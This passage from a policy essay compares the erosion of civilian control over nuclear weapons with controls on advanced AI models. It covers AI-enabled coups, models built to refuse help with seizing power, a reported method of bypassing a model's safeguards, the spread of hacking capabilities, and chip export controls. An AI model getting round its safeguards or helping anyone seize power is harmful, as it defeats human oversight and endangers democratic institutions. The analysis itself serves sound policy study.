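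Scarry thought atomic weapons dangerous to democracy because a president needed only a few crews to use them. Orvil Anderson still needed bomber crews willing to fly, but a leader with capable AI agents might need almost nobody's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore propose building models that refuse to help anyone seize power, including the head of the government or of the company that made them. Such models would provide some of the restraint that Feaver looks for in people, but they would also be the sort of constrained model that the Pentagon distrusts. Anthropic suspects that no company can yet build safeguards that nobody can get around, so a model's refusal would be a weaker barrier than a plutonium core locked in another building.

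### Controls that weaken as capabilities spread

Civilian custody of the bomb eroded over about fifteen years, but limits on access to AI have loosened much faster. In April about 50 organisations could use Mythos. By 12 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. When the government objected to a method of bypassing those safeguards, Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capabilities it exposed.

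*Mythos and AI enabled coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no credible reason to expect other leading companies to stay far behind. It predicts that similar hacking abilities will reach rivals and eventually open models, whose weights anyone can download. Fewer people would then be needed to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure. The spread would also reduce the danger of exclusive access, because a government's opponents would have the same tools. The essay focuses on the first effect, which is probably the right emphasis for hacking because attackers can choose a single weak target while defenders have many to repair.

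Control of the bomb weakened because other countries learned to build it and because American presidents transferred more weapons to their own armed forces. The Soviet test helped cause those transfers, but the United States could still decide at each step who held its weapons. With AI, the spread of a capability may be enough to defeat restrictions on who holds it. If an open model from another country could do what Mythos does, restrictions on Anthropic would bind its customers and hardly anyone else.

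Controls on advanced chips offer some hope of slowing this. Because chips are physical, expensive and made by few firms, several of the works Hatz reviews propose controlling them much as governments control uranium and plutonium. She also notes that inspectors cannot detect chips by their radiation, and that hardware controls become much less effective once someone releases a model's trained weights. Limiting chips is far more effective at delaying the training of new models than at recalling existing ones.

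Controls can also tighten over time. The United States began with a strict atomic law and relaxed it in practice. With AI it began with few controls, then within ten days in June 2026 went from disclaiming any licensing power to switching off two models. Future presidents may tighten controls after an incident and loosen them under pressure from industry, so a law should state who has to prove what at each stage. The Agreed Concepts of 1952 moved the burden of proof from the military to the Commission without much notice. For AI, Congress could require officials to justify each restriction again after a fixed period, and require companies to show that their safeguards work before releasing a model with dangerous abilities.

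Congress could also plan for when a restriction stops working. The organisations with early access to Mythos were using it to find and repair flaws before attackers could find them, which is a sensible use of a lead of a few months. The June order interrupted that work. Camille Stewart Gloster, a security consultant quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, said it would cut short defenders' early experimentation. A better order would have let these organisations continue while the government examined the risk, as the exemption for trusted partners did two weeks later.
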